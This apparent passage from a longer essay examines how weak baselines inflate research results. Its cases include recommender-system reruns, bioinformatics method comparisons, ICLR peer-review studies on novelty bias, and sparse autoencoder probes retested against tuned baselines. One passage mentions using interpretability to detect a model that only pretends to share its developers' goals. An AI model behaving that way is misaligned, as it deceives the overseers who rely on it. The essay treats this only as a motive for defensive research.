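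People who rerun old methods can also have a stake in the result. A paper in which a nearest-neighbour method from the 1990s beats a dozen celebrated networks is striking, while one that confirms the published ranking may be hard to publish, so they have a reason to work harder on the old method than on the new one. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned the old methods afresh but left nearly all the networks alone. This was reasonable, since the networks' inventors had already chosen settings for the same datasets, but the inventors' search may have been less thorough.

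### MovieLens and the Netflix Prize

Rendle and colleagues compare two settings that come closer to differing only in rewards. In both, the task is to predict how many stars a person will give a film, and the measure is root mean squared error, which gives large mistakes extra weight. Researchers published new methods for about five years on MovieLens 10M, a public collection of ten million ratings. In the Netflix Prize, won in 2009, teams could use any method and competed for a million dollars by trying to cut the error of Netflix's own system by 10%.

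The main baseline in both settings is matrix factorisation. It describes each person and each film by a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. The results for MovieLens were:

| Method | Error in earlier papers | Error in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, trained by gradient descent | 0.8256 and 0.803 | 0.7720 |
| Matrix factorisation, Bayesian version | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
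| Best new method (2017) | 0.7634 | not rerun |

Earlier papers had ranked the Bayesian version among the worst methods, but it tied with the best in the rerun. Readers could have spotted a problem sooner, because two papers had reported 0.8256 and 0.803 for essentially the same method under different names. That difference of about 0.023 is larger than the 0.018 by which new methods improved between 2013 and 2017.

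Rendle and colleagues also reduced the error to 0.7485 with more elaborate versions of matrix factorisation from the Netflix Prize years. Those versions used information about which films each person had rated in the test set, but not the ratings. This was normal in the competition, and leaving the information out made the results only slightly worse. The tie between 0.7633 and 0.7634 is safer evidence because it does not depend on this information.

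In the Netflix Prize, early results for plain matrix factorisation had errors of 0.94 and 0.93. Contestants kept working on the same method and eventually reached 0.8985. The later figures come from a slightly easier set of ratings, and after allowing for this, the improvement from 0.93 is about 0.025. By comparison, the leading entry, which combined many models, improved by about 0.01 between the progress prizes of 2007 and 2008.

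Rendle and colleagues attribute the contrast to rewards, since the Netflix contest rewarded a low error while journals and conferences rewarded a new method. Two other differences support their explanation. The Netflix data was ten times larger, so each run needed far more computing, and the contestants had older machines. If limited computing were the cause, the Netflix baselines should have been the weaker ones. The MovieLens papers came years after the contest began, when its participants had already published what worked, so MovieLens researchers had more knowledge to draw on.

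The scale of the Netflix contest weakens the case for novelty bias. The prize money attracted many teams, and the best of many attempts at matrix factorisation will beat the best of a few, even if nobody working on MovieLens was careless. Netflix also ran a public leaderboard based on hidden ratings, which immediately showed teams when others were doing better. Readers of the MovieLens papers had no similar check. The contrast could therefore reflect the number of people involved or the visibility of the scores, as well as a preference for novelty. It also comes from only one pair of settings, and Rendle and colleagues explained the difference after seeing it.

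The Netflix contestants had every reason to get a low error, but their early scores show that they still ran matrix factorisation badly at first, so a poor first attempt can happen without any reward for weak baselines. They later returned to the method and improved it, while the poor MovieLens figures stayed in circulation for years. Two papers give exactly the same 0.8197 for the Bayesian version, which suggests that one copied it. The rewards probably had more effect on whether anyone corrected a weak baseline than on whether it was weak to begin with.

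### The same methods judged by inventors and outsiders

Another approach is to have different people compare the same methods. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) reported that papers introducing a new method often found it better than existing ones, "but never worse". This could mean that new methods really are better, so outsiders have to check the same comparisons.

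Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, studied methods that clean up the raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA at about 450,000 places in the genome. They looked for pairs of methods that the newer method's inventors had compared and that people who had invented neither method had compared later. They then counted how often the newer method came out ahead, with a tie counting as half.

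| Comparisons | By the newer method's inventors | By people who invented neither |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Separate experiments within papers | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

Real progress cannot explain the difference between the columns, because a better method should also win when outsiders test it. But the outsiders' figures are above 50%, so the newer methods are probably somewhat better on average.

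This design cannot rule out the publication filter. If every inventor compared the methods fairly but only those whose own method won published their results, the table would look much the same.

Some of the outsiders were not perfectly neutral either, because they were introducing a third method and would have wanted it to outperform both older ones. They had no obvious reason to prefer one of the older methods, but they may have run both carelessly. Buchka and colleagues add that the person who collected the data knew which papers came from inventors and sometimes had to interpret unclear graphs. They could not calculate confidence intervals because many of the comparisons overlap.

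Researchers with no stake in a comparison can still influence its result. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position Paper*, cite a neutral comparison of methods for predicting patients' survival in which almost any method, even a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank, depending on which datasets and measures the researchers used and how they averaged the scores.

### Exchanging the test conditions

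Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, tested how much a method's success depends on the conditions its inventors chose. They took two tasks, sorting cancer patients into subtypes and finding genes whose activity differs between groups, and chose two papers with new methods for each. After reproducing the published results, they tested each method with the datasets, rival methods and measures from the other paper on the same task. They fixed the settings before looking at the results to avoid favouring either method.

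Three of the four methods did worse under the other paper's conditions. Nießl and colleagues also swapped the datasets, competing methods and measures one at a time, and found that the datasets caused most of the decline. The same outside team ran every method under both sets of conditions, so the decline cannot be due to who ran them.

The two cancer papers show how easily such conditions can differ. One tested its method, PINSPlus, on 34 datasets against three other methods, while the other tested its method, NEMO, on ten datasets against nine. All ten of NEMO's cancer types were among the 34, but the two teams had prepared the data differently. Only one competing method appeared in both papers, and one team let it divide patients into at most five groups while the other allowed 15. None of these choices is obviously wrong, and a reader could not tell whether the teams made them out of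 habit or to help their own methods.

For these four methods, then, the choice of datasets mattered more than the choice of baselines. Authors can include every relevant baseline, tune each one well and still get a flattering result. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found a similar case in recommender systems, where one network easily beat every older method on a dataset of music purchases. More than half of the test items had never appeared in the training data, and the network tended to rank such items at the top of its lists, although it could not have learned anything about them. When the researchers removed those items, the network lost the comparison.

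Four methods are too few for a general estimate. Nießl and colleagues needed papers with public code that reproduced the results, and such papers were so rare that they stopped after finding two for each task. Because these papers were unusually open, their comparisons may be better than most.

Nießl and colleagues suggest that differences in expertise and field of application may explain part of the decline. Researchers test their methods on the kind of data they know and adjust them until they work on it. Adjustment alone may have this effect, judging by the NAS design for language models. It trailed the LSTM by 1.4 points on the Penn Treebank, the dataset used in its automated search, and by 3.9 on Wikitext-2. Melis and colleagues suspect that the design had overfitted to the Penn Treebank, though they would want more tests to be sure. If they are right, the search made the design do relatively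 better on the dataset it used, without any inventor's attachment to an idea.

### Knowing one's own method best

Inventors know their own method better than its competitors, and none of these designs fully separates the effect of this familiarity from that of a wish to win. Because of this familiarity, Buchka and colleagues expect some bias to remain even if authors reported everything openly. Outsiders who have never used a new method may also run it badly, so part of the fall from 94.7% to 64.3% could come from their mistakes, and the fair figure might lie between the two.

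Herrmann and colleagues blame the problem on a general lack of awareness that a comparison in the paper introducing a method is weak evidence, especially when the paper's authors know the new method much better than the others. They do not believe that deliberate actions by individuals caused it. But they also describe the bias towards publishing positive results as a strong incentive to make a new method look superior. They don't try to measure how much each factor contributes.

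In the MovieLens rerun, experts ran both the old and new methods. One of the people who reran matrix factorisation had written the software they used, and another had invented some of the extended versions and belonged to the team that won the Netflix Prize, so they were far from neutral. The best new method, run by its inventors, had an error of 0.7634, and the Bayesian version of matrix factorisation, run by experts in it, had 0.7633. The earlier figure of 0.8197 for matrix factorisation may therefore reflect a lack of experience as much as a lack of effort.

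Expertise mattered less in other cases. Nobody needs experience to recommend the most popular products, or to try several values for a setting instead of fixing it. Unfamiliarity with a baseline can explain why an author tuned it badly, but not why an author never tried to tune it.

People's familiarity with a method also depends on whether they have had reason to practise using it. Rendle and colleagues tuned matrix factorisation trained by gradient descent by trying only eight combinations of settings, in a range they chose because similar values had worked in the Netflix Prize. Contestants had found those values while competing for money that they could win with an old method.

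## What reviewers reward

Rendle and colleagues blamed the weak MovieLens baselines on journals and conferences that reward new methods. If they are right, we would expect reviewers to mark papers down for lacking novelty even when the results are good. ICLR is a good place to check because it publishes reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Counts of published papers leave out the rejected ones, and both sources leave out studies that authors never submitted.

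### Complaints and scores at ICLR

An ICLR reviewer scores each paper from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation and contribution, gives an overall rating, and lists strengths and weaknesses. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to categorize the strengths and weaknesses listed for 4,000 papers from 2024 and 2025. They then fitted a model that predicts the overall rating from these categories and the length of the review. The coefficients below show how strongly each category moves the prediction, in either direction.

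| What the reviewer mentioned | Size of coefficient |
|---|---|
| Weakness in novelty or contribution | 0.47 |
| Weakness in experiments | 0.32 |
| Weakness in method or technical soundness | 0.23 |
| Weakness in motivation | 0.20 |
| Strength in results | 0.19 |
| Strength in novelty or contribution | 0.18 |

Complaints about novelty count for about one and a half times as much as complaints about experiments. Complaints about results, such as marginal gains, don't appear among the top features, which go down to 0.18. At first sight, then, reviewers mind weak results much less than a lack of novelty.

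That reading is too strong, because authors seldom submit a method that loses. Nearly all the speed comparisons that McGreivy and Hakim audited were reported as wins. If reviewers rarely have reason to complain that a method loses, that complaint will get a small coefficient even if it leads to rejection when they make it. The model is also weak, scoring 0.49 on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.43 when it used only review length. Kargaran and colleagues describe all their findings as correlations.

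The complaints about experiments matter more for baselines. The most common were insufficient or weak baselines, too few datasets, missing ablations and poor reproducibility. Reviewers therefore do punish neglected baselines when they notice them, which counts against the simplest version of the reward explanation, that authors have nothing to lose. But reviewers can spot a missing baseline far more easily than an undertuned one, which would give authors a reason to add baselines but little reason to tune them. The feature-selection studies fit this pattern, since authors added baselines over the years and their new methods still won on most datasets.

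Authors also often have time to run a missing baseline after reviewers ask for it, but not to make their method more original. ICLR lets authors reply to reviews, and reviewers raised 17% of their ratings in 2024 and 23% in 2025 after the replies. An author who knows this may sensibly work on novelty before the deadline and run the baseline only if a reviewer asks for it.

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, analyzed all 75,859 reviews of the 19,494 submissions to ICLR 2026. They measured how much the scores for contribution, soundness and presentation each help to predict the overall rating, averaged over every combination of the other two. Contribution accounted for 47% of the predictive power, followed by soundness and then presentation. Results for 2025 were similar.

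This is weaker evidence of novelty bias than it looks, because contribution covers more than novelty. A large gain over the state of the art is also a contribution, so reviewers who cared only about such gains could produce the same 47%. Reviewers may also settle on an overall rating first and choose a contribution score to match. In Kargaran and colleagues' data, papers accepted as posters, the ordinary form of acceptance, scored higher than rejected papers by 0.40 points on contribution and 0.36 on soundness, a small difference between the two criteria.

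Kitch and Shah also found that the scores interact. Raising one criterion by a point adds about 0.4 to the overall rating (on a scale from 0 to 10) when the other two are low, and about 1.2 when they are high. So a new idea does little to raise the rating of a paper that the reviewer considers unsound, and it gets full credit only if the experiments look convincing. This gives authors a reason to make their comparisons look strong, but whether the comparisons have to be strong depends on how well reviewers can check them.

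### How reviewers argue about novelty

Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, studied what ICLR reviewers write when they judge novelty. They searched the 2025 reviews for words such as "incremental" and "prior work", took the 200 papers with the most such discussion, and dropped 18 whose reviewers weren't really assessing novelty. Because the remaining 182 were selected for heavy discussion of novelty, they can't show how often novelty decides whether a paper is accepted. ICLR accepted 50 of them, or 27%, compared with about 32% of all submissions that year, and chance could explain the gap.

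The reviewers often independently checked the authors' claims about earlier work, and some assessed each claimed contribution separately. They also tried to distinguish real conceptual advances from improvements in implementation. Spending a week tuning the old customer-message classifier is an improvement in implementation, so by this standard the result has little novelty, even though it would change what readers believe about every method reported to beat that classifier.

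Reviewers don't judge novelty consistently. When Afzal and colleagues used a language model to compare human assessments of the same paper, the humans reached the same conclusion about novelty 62.8% of the time. Authors can't predict these judgements well, which weakens the incentive to pursue novelty. But a new architecture is still a safer bet than a retuned old one, because reviewers can at least debate whether the new one is novel.

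*Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, a 2026 study of automated reviewing, suggests that reviewers want both novelty and better results. Its checklist of reviewer behavior lists a perceived lack of novelty among the most common and critical reasons for rejection in its set of reviews. According to the same checklist, good results must clearly improve on strong, up-to-date baselines, and reviewers distrust papers that seem to have weakened their baselines on purpose. If a new method is only as good as the old one, its author can meet all three demands only by weakening a baseline in a way that reviewers don't notice.

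### Shortcuts

Rogers and Augenstein (2020), in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, explain such preferences without assuming that reviewers want flashy papers. Reviewers in natural language processing (NLP) have to rank papers that are hard to compare, such as one with an incomplete evaluation and one with a narrow use. They are unpaid and in a hurry, so they fall back on rules of thumb. They check whether a paper beats the state of the art, and they distrust simple methods, because a typical accepted paper contains a sophisticated neural network and a simple solution looks like too little work. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* and Diaz-Rodriguez's "complexity premium" describe much the same suspicion of simplicity.

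A well-tuned old method may pass reviewers' test for state-of-the-art results, since it can hold the record, but it fails their test for novelty. A complicated new method compared with a poorly tuned old one passes both.

Rogers and Augenstein also think that reviewers replace the question of how good a paper is with easier ones, such as whether there is an obvious way to improve it. They use this to explain why short papers are accepted less often than long ones. In 2020, the language-processing conference EMNLP accepted 24.6% of long papers and 16.7% of short ones, and the gap was also about eight points at two other conferences. Short papers have less room for experiments, so it's easier to think of one that is missing. Short papers could also be weaker, which Rogers and Augenstein don't test. Their essay argues from experience, like those of Lipton and Steinhardt or Lin. They add that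 its anonymous reviewers were disappointed that it proposed nothing new.

In *LazyReview*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for these shortcuts in real reviews. They started with 684 reviews of language-processing papers from 2022 and used GPT-4 to pick out passages that might dismiss a paper without good reason. Experienced reviewers then labelled 500 of these. The most common type was an unjustified demand for extra experiments, followed by "not enough novelty" and complaints about language errors. Complaints that a method was too simple or did not beat the state of the art were rarer in this set.

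One reviewer in the collection admitted that a method was better at identifying which sense of a word a text uses, but called it incremental and not "an eye-opener". This is the pattern the essayists describe, in which reviewers give little credit for a real gain from an unexciting method. It is harder to tell how often this happens, because GPT-4 chose the passages for looking lazy. The counts therefore show which lazy complaints are common, not what share of all reviews contain one. Reviewers may also write "not novel" about a paper they dislike for other reasons, since the complaint takes one sentence and needs no evidence.

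Demands for extra experiments, the most common type, can add baselines that are poorly tuned. If a reviewer asks for five more comparisons without saying why any of them matters, a team with limited time will run each one quickly, probably with default settings.

Researchers who distrust reviewers often cite famous rejections. The example closest to a tuned baseline is RoBERTa, a version of BERT retrained with better settings and more data. ICLR rejected it for its 2020 conference, and the area chair, who makes the recommendation after the reviews, considered its novelty limited. Rogers and Augenstein mention ELMo, a method for representing words in context, which got low scores at ICLR and then won an award at another conference. These examples are weak evidence of bias, because people tend to forget the simple papers that reviewers rightly rejected. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?*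 (2021) found that ICLR papers from 2017 to 2019 that later became highly cited were more likely to have divided their reviewers, so some famous papers will have poor reviews even if reviewers have no bias against simplicity.

### Experiments on reviewers

Review texts can't show what a reviewer would have written if the same paper had reported a different result. Emerson and colleagues tested this in medicine in a 2010 randomised trial, sending an invented study of antibiotics in surgery to reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. Some reviewers received a version in which one treatment worked better, and others an almost identical version that found no difference. About 97% recommended publishing the positive version, compared with 80% for the other. Reviewers also found about half as many of the planted errors in the positive version, and rated its methods more highly although the methods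 sections were the same.

The result about errors is the most relevant to baselines. It suggests that reviewers, like authors, look harder for mistakes when a result disappoints them. If machine learning reviewers do the same, they are least likely to notice a weak baseline when it has made the proposed method look better.

The trial also shows that reviewers can prefer positive results without any interest in novelty, since both versions tested the same treatments. But the comparison with machine learning is loose. If two antibiotic treatments work equally well, a surgeon can choose the cheaper one, whereas a new classifier that matches the old one gives most people no reason to switch, so a reviewer could fairly value it less. And 80% of reviewers in the trial still supported the version that found no difference.

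A bias of that size could matter more at a crowded conference. Kitch and Shah estimate that about 30% of ICLR 2026 decisions would have changed if one randomly chosen reviewer had moved their rating by one level. Their estimate uses a simplified model in which ICLR accepts the papers with the highest average ratings.

To separate novelty bias from SOTA chasing, an experimenter would need four versions of the same paper, with either a new method or a well-tuned old one, and either a win over the best existing score or a tie. Reviewers with a novelty bias would prefer the new method whether it won or tied, while reviewers who reward SOTA chasing would prefer the win whichever method produced it. A fifth version, with a win over a visibly weaker baseline, would show how much reviewers mark a paper down for a weak baseline. Emerson and colleagues varied only the result, so their trial can't show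 how reviewers respond to novelty or to weak baselines.

Such experiments are easy to run on language models, which can review altered papers in bulk. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) found that weakening a paper's contribution lowered the model's scores only slightly, and the drop wasn't statistically significant. The model may barely reward contribution, or it may have failed to notice the change.

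Language models are a poor substitute for human reviewers here because their reviews emphasize and favor different things. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) sorts the weaknesses that reviewers mention repeatedly into 14 groups, including weak comparisons with baselines and limited novelty. Weak baselines were especially common in the models' reviews, while human reviewers more often raised the amount of computation required. If conferences use models to help with reviewing, authors may face more requests for missing baselines. But the models will have the same trouble as people in spotting an undertuned baseline unless they can rerun the code.

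### Evidence that evaluators penalise novelty

Other research seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) note that both reviewers and early citations undervalue novel work, so they don't let measures of novelty decide any result in their study of ICLR.

In 2016, Boudreau and colleagues reported an experiment at a medical school that randomly assigned evaluators to grant proposals. They counted a proposal as novel if it combined medical keywords that earlier publications hadn't combined, and the most novel proposals got lower scores. A year later, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan published a study that measured the novelty of scientific papers by whether they cited unusual combinations of journals. Highly novel papers were more likely to become very widely cited in the long run, but they gathered fewer citations in their first years and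 tended to appear in less prestigious journals.

Both studies measure how far a piece of work is from everything before it. ICLR reviewers who complain about novelty usually mean something narrower. In the sample from Kargaran and colleagues, their most frequent novelty complaint was overlap with earlier work, which is possible only if someone has already worked on much the same problem. Reviewers could therefore want a new method and still be wary of a new problem. Rogers and Augenstein describe both attitudes in one essay. They say that reviewers can judge a paper with clear predecessors and a leaderboard table much more easily than an entirely new idea, so majority votes favour safe, incremental work.

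Evidence from ICLR suggests a limited preference for new topics. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) sorted 50,289 submissions from 2021 to 2026 by research topic and compared ten fast-growing topics, such as language-model agents, with ten older ones that were shrinking or growing slowly, such as graph neural networks.

| Group of topics | Average acceptance rate, 2025 | Average acceptance rate, 2026 |
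|---|---|---|
| Ten fast-growing | 40.5% | 32.5% |
| Ten older | 27.5% | 24.6% |

But the growing topics had at least 30 submissions each in 2025, so they were fashionable rather than unprecedented. Xu and colleagues also can't tell whether reviewers favoured these topics or better researchers moved into them. Some of the difference arises after the reviews. Among papers with an average score near 5.5, ICLR accepted about 70% in the five most favoured topics and 24% in the five least favoured.

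Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Replication to Redesign*, had a small language model choose between pairs of ICLR submissions and ranked the papers by its choices. They measured the novelty of a paper's topic by how much its abstract differed from the most similar one at the conference. The papers the model ranked highest were less novel by this measure than those human reviewers favoured.

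The distinction between method and topic therefore reconciles much of the evidence. Reviewers reward a new method on a familiar problem and are warier of work with no predecessors. But the grant evaluators and ICLR reviewers also differed in two other ways that could explain the same results. The grant evaluators had to guess whether an untried idea would work, while ICLR reviewers see finished experiments. The grant evaluators also worked in medicine, where a failed project may cost far more than a failed training run. Under any of these explanations, some reviewers can be biased against novelty while others, doing a different job, are biased towards it.

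If the distinction is right, it makes weak baselines more likely. A familiar problem has many more old methods to neglect than a completely new one, and researchers may have spent years improving them. Reviewers who ask for a new method on a familiar problem are asking researchers to beat existing methods where that is hardest, as it was for those who worked on MovieLens.

### Rules for reviewers

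Many venues have written rules against these habits. ICLR's 2025 reviewer guide stated that a lack of state-of-the-art results was not in itself a reason to reject a paper. The same year, NeurIPS told its reviewers that originality doesn't require an entirely new method and that fresh insight from evaluating existing methods is equally valuable. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) goes further. Its reviewers decide whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested, and its criteria don't allow rejecting a paper merely because the method isn't novel enough.

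At TMLR, then, a paper showing that the old classifier reaches 84.5% should be publishable, and one claiming that a new classifier beats it should be rejected unless the authors tuned both. If reviewers' rewards lead researchers to neglect baselines, TMLR papers should have better baselines than similar conference papers. But a difference may also arise because researchers who value careful experiments choose TMLR.

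At ICML, the third of the large general conferences, reviewers in 2026 assessed soundness, presentation, significance and originality, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). High-impact ideas had to meet the same standard of soundness as any others. Because the form separates originality from significance, its scores could show which matters more to reviewers, which ICLR's single contribution score cannot. The analysis would need the scores of rejected papers as well as accepted ones.

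The language-processing conferences have the most detailed rules. In 2021 ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for most of them, adopted a list of shortcuts that reviewers should avoid, based on Rogers and Augenstein's essay. Under these rules, reviewers should not dismiss a paper because its method is simple or its score is below the latest record, and they should cite the earlier work if they call the results "not novel".

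There is little evidence that such rules change decisions, and some of the evidence is discouraging. In 2023, two years after the list was introduced, the organisers of ACL reported that these shortcuts accounted for 24.3% of the review problems that authors complained about. Without a figure from before 2021, we can't tell whether the list helped. Rogers and Augenstein cite an older case from 2013, when the AI conference AAAI wanted to accept exciting but imperfect papers and told reviewers how to combine their separate scores into an overall recommendation, but reviewers often ignored the instructions.

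Reviewers may also find the rules hard to apply. When Purkayastha and colleagues asked two people to label passages with the original list, the pair's agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Better descriptions and worked examples raised it to 0.52. In a separate experiment, reviewers rewrote reviews with or without labels marking the lazy passages, and judges found the reviews written with labels more thorough and more useful to authors. Clearer rules can improve what reviewers write, though the experiment didn't test whether reviewers would accept different papers.

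Creating a new place to publish had a more visible effect. In 2020 EMNLP introduced *Findings*, a second tier for solid papers, whether or not they seemed important. It accepted 15.5% of submissions, on top of the 22.4% in the main conference. Rogers and Augenstein doubted that it would change reviewers' preferences. They expected reviewers to score unfashionable papers lower to steer them into the second tier, which counts for less in job and grant applications.

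Reviewers' habits may matter more than any of these rules. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) includes instructions for an automated reviewer, described as a distillation of the official guidance from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, ACL and TMLR. The instructions rank novelty as "most important", which contradicts TMLR's criteria.

In 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a different remedy, a track at machine learning conferences for refutations and critiques, where researchers could publish papers that challenge earlier results. Anyone who found that earlier authors had undertuned an old method would then have a respectable place to report it. The track would reward finding weak baselines without requiring ordinary reviewers to change their tastes. It would also raise the original authors' risk of being refuted, but judging by the models discussed earlier, this risk may not deter them,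 and easy publication can reward careless critics too. Reviewers for the track would need to ask whether the critics had tuned the new method as thoroughly as the old one.

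## Sparse autoencoders tested against simple baselines

Lin and Rendle retuned old methods that they knew well and had reasons to like. In one well-documented case in AI safety, by contrast, several of the people who found the stronger baselines had worked on the new technique, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), and hoped it would succeed. An SAE is a network that represents a language model's internal activations as a few active features, ideally ones a person can interpret.

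A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, its activations, and updates the list layer by layer. A single position in the list often responds to several unrelated subjects, so the raw numbers tell a person little. One popular explanation is that the model stores more concepts than the list has positions by giving each concept its own direction. An SAE tries to find those directions by approximating the activations x as

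x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m·d_m + b,

where each d is a direction, each z is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. There are many more features than positions, but for any one token almost every z is zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_m|),

so the SAE has to reproduce the activations accurately while keeping few features active, and λ sets the balance. Nobody tells it which concepts to look for. Afterwards, researchers usually have a language model read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and write a label for it, such as "mentions of living rooms".

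If the features matched a model's own concepts, safety researchers could see what it was representing without deciding in advance what to search for. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote in March 2025 that they wanted tools good enough to debug mysterious failures or to find out whether a model was only pretending to share its developers' goals.

But nobody has a list of the model's true concepts to check an SAE against, so early papers relied mostly on internal measures, such as the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² at a given number of active features. These measures are easy to improve, and new SAE designs improved them, but the measures only compare SAEs with each other. A new SAE can beat every earlier one and still be less useful than a method without one, just as CVAE beat CDL while both lost to nearest neighbours.

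### Early wins for SAE probes

A downstream task is a practical test of whether a technique is useful beyond its own internal measures. Classification was the obvious choice for SAEs. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained directly on a model's activations, for example to detect whether a prompt asks for something dangerous. An SAE probe is trained on the SAE's features instead. If a few features already match the concept, the SAE probe should need fewer training examples and be harder to mislead.

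In October 2024, a team at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes at detecting misuse of biology on a single dataset. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels then tried more than 60 datasets during a two-week research sprint supervised by Neel Nanda, who also worked on the DeepMind report. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. SAE probes beat the best of five ordinary methods 27% of the time, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. When they flipped 30% of the training labels, SAE probes won on up to about 40% of datasets. When they flipped more, SAE probes won on more than 60%.

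They concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit, and claimed in the post's title that SAE probing was good for "absolutely something". They made the comparison carefully, tuning the ordinary methods and deliberately picking the best of the five on the test data, which made the baseline stronger than it would be in practice. But they also chose among many SAEs by how often each one won on the test data. A method that wins on 27% of datasets helps only people who can tell in advance which datasets those are.

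### The toolkit test

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this last point on 113 classification datasets. The tasks ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers ran their main experiments on Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, using a public collection of SAEs called Gemma Scope, and repeated the core ones on a Llama model.

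For each SAE probe, they ranked the features by how much their average activation differed between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared choosing from five ordinary methods with choosing from the same five plus SAE probes. The ordinary methods were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a small neural network, with ten settings tried for each. In both cases, they picked the method with the highest AUC on validation data before looking at the test data.

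Having an extra method to choose from can lower the test score. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on both the validation and test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.88. A practitioner with SAE probes picks the SAE probe and scores 0.02 lower on the test data than with logistic regression. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner with SAE probes chose one for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly.

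Kantamneni and colleagues expected that result, since an SAE throws away some of the information in the activations. They then tried four harder conditions in which they thought SAEs should have an edge:

- Scarce data, with 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples.
- Class imbalance, where positive examples made up between 5% and 95% of the data.
- Label noise, with up to half the training labels flipped.
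- Shifted data, where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, for instance by being in another language.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any level of the first three conditions, although practitioners chose them for up to 40 datasets in each. Flipped labels make validation scores unreliable, so for label noise the researchers dropped the toolkit test and compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The label noise result seems the least settled, because Smith and colleagues still read the probing work as showing an advantage for SAEs when labels are highly corrupted.

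On shifted data, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. For example, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 after translation into French because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Subhash and Josh had blamed earlier failures of this kind on training SAEs mainly on English text. Different training data could fix that, so it is a flaw of these SAEs more than of SAE probes in general.

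They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs were perhaps slightly better for probing, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The internal measures improved over the same period.

### Three gains that disappeared

The Anthropic result still needed explaining. Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last token of each text, whereas Anthropic's SAE probes used each feature's maximum activation over all the tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tried Anthropic's method on 60 of their datasets, first against the same last-token baselines and then against a stronger one.

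| SAE probe | Ordinary probe | SAE win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two, chosen on validation data | Better of last token and attention probe, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

These rates correspond to roughly 1, 12 and 5 wins on 60 datasets, so the exact percentages mean little. But an author who stopped at the second row would have had a publishable result in favor of SAEs.

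The weakness of Anthropic's baseline is easy to miss because it pooled the raw activations the same way as the SAE features, by taking the maximum over all tokens. For an SAE feature, that maximum has a clear meaning, such as whether the text mentions living rooms anywhere. Each position in the raw activations mixes many concepts, so its maximum means very little, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooling raw activations this way worked poorly. Their attention probe instead learns which tokens matter. It learns two vectors, q and v, and averages the scores x_t·v over the tokens, giving more weight to tokens where x_t·q is large. Gallifant and colleagues also reported in 2025 that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets, but according to Kantamneni and colleagues, that study compared pooled SAE probes only with single-token baselines, as in the second row.

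SAEs also seemed useful for finding faults in datasets. One SAE feature that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences often responded to sentences labelled as grammatical in a well-known grammar dataset. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, they disagreed with a quarter of the labels. In another dataset, the best feature for telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing responded to full stops, because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with one. Logistic regression also revealed both faults, though they had seemed to require an interpretable method to find. Nanda suggested running an ordinary logistic regression probe over a large body of general text to see which tokens it responded to most, and it responded to punctuation. Logistic regression also picked out the mislabelled sentences.

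SAEs kept one advantage here, because the single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences that the dataset had mislabelled. But the two were about equally accurate on the whole corrected test set, so the feature must have made more mistakes than logistic regression on the correctly labelled ones.

The third gain, on some very noisy datasets, vanished when the researchers chose methods by validation scores instead of test scores. They concluded that the earlier wins were probably due to chance.

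In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly misled them at first, and that the improvement disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They found this discouraging because "we really wanted SAEs to win!" Researchers seldom describe such experiences in public, and this account is more direct evidence about motive than a count or a rerun. It shows competent people accepting a comparison for a while because it came out as they hoped, with no intention to mislead.

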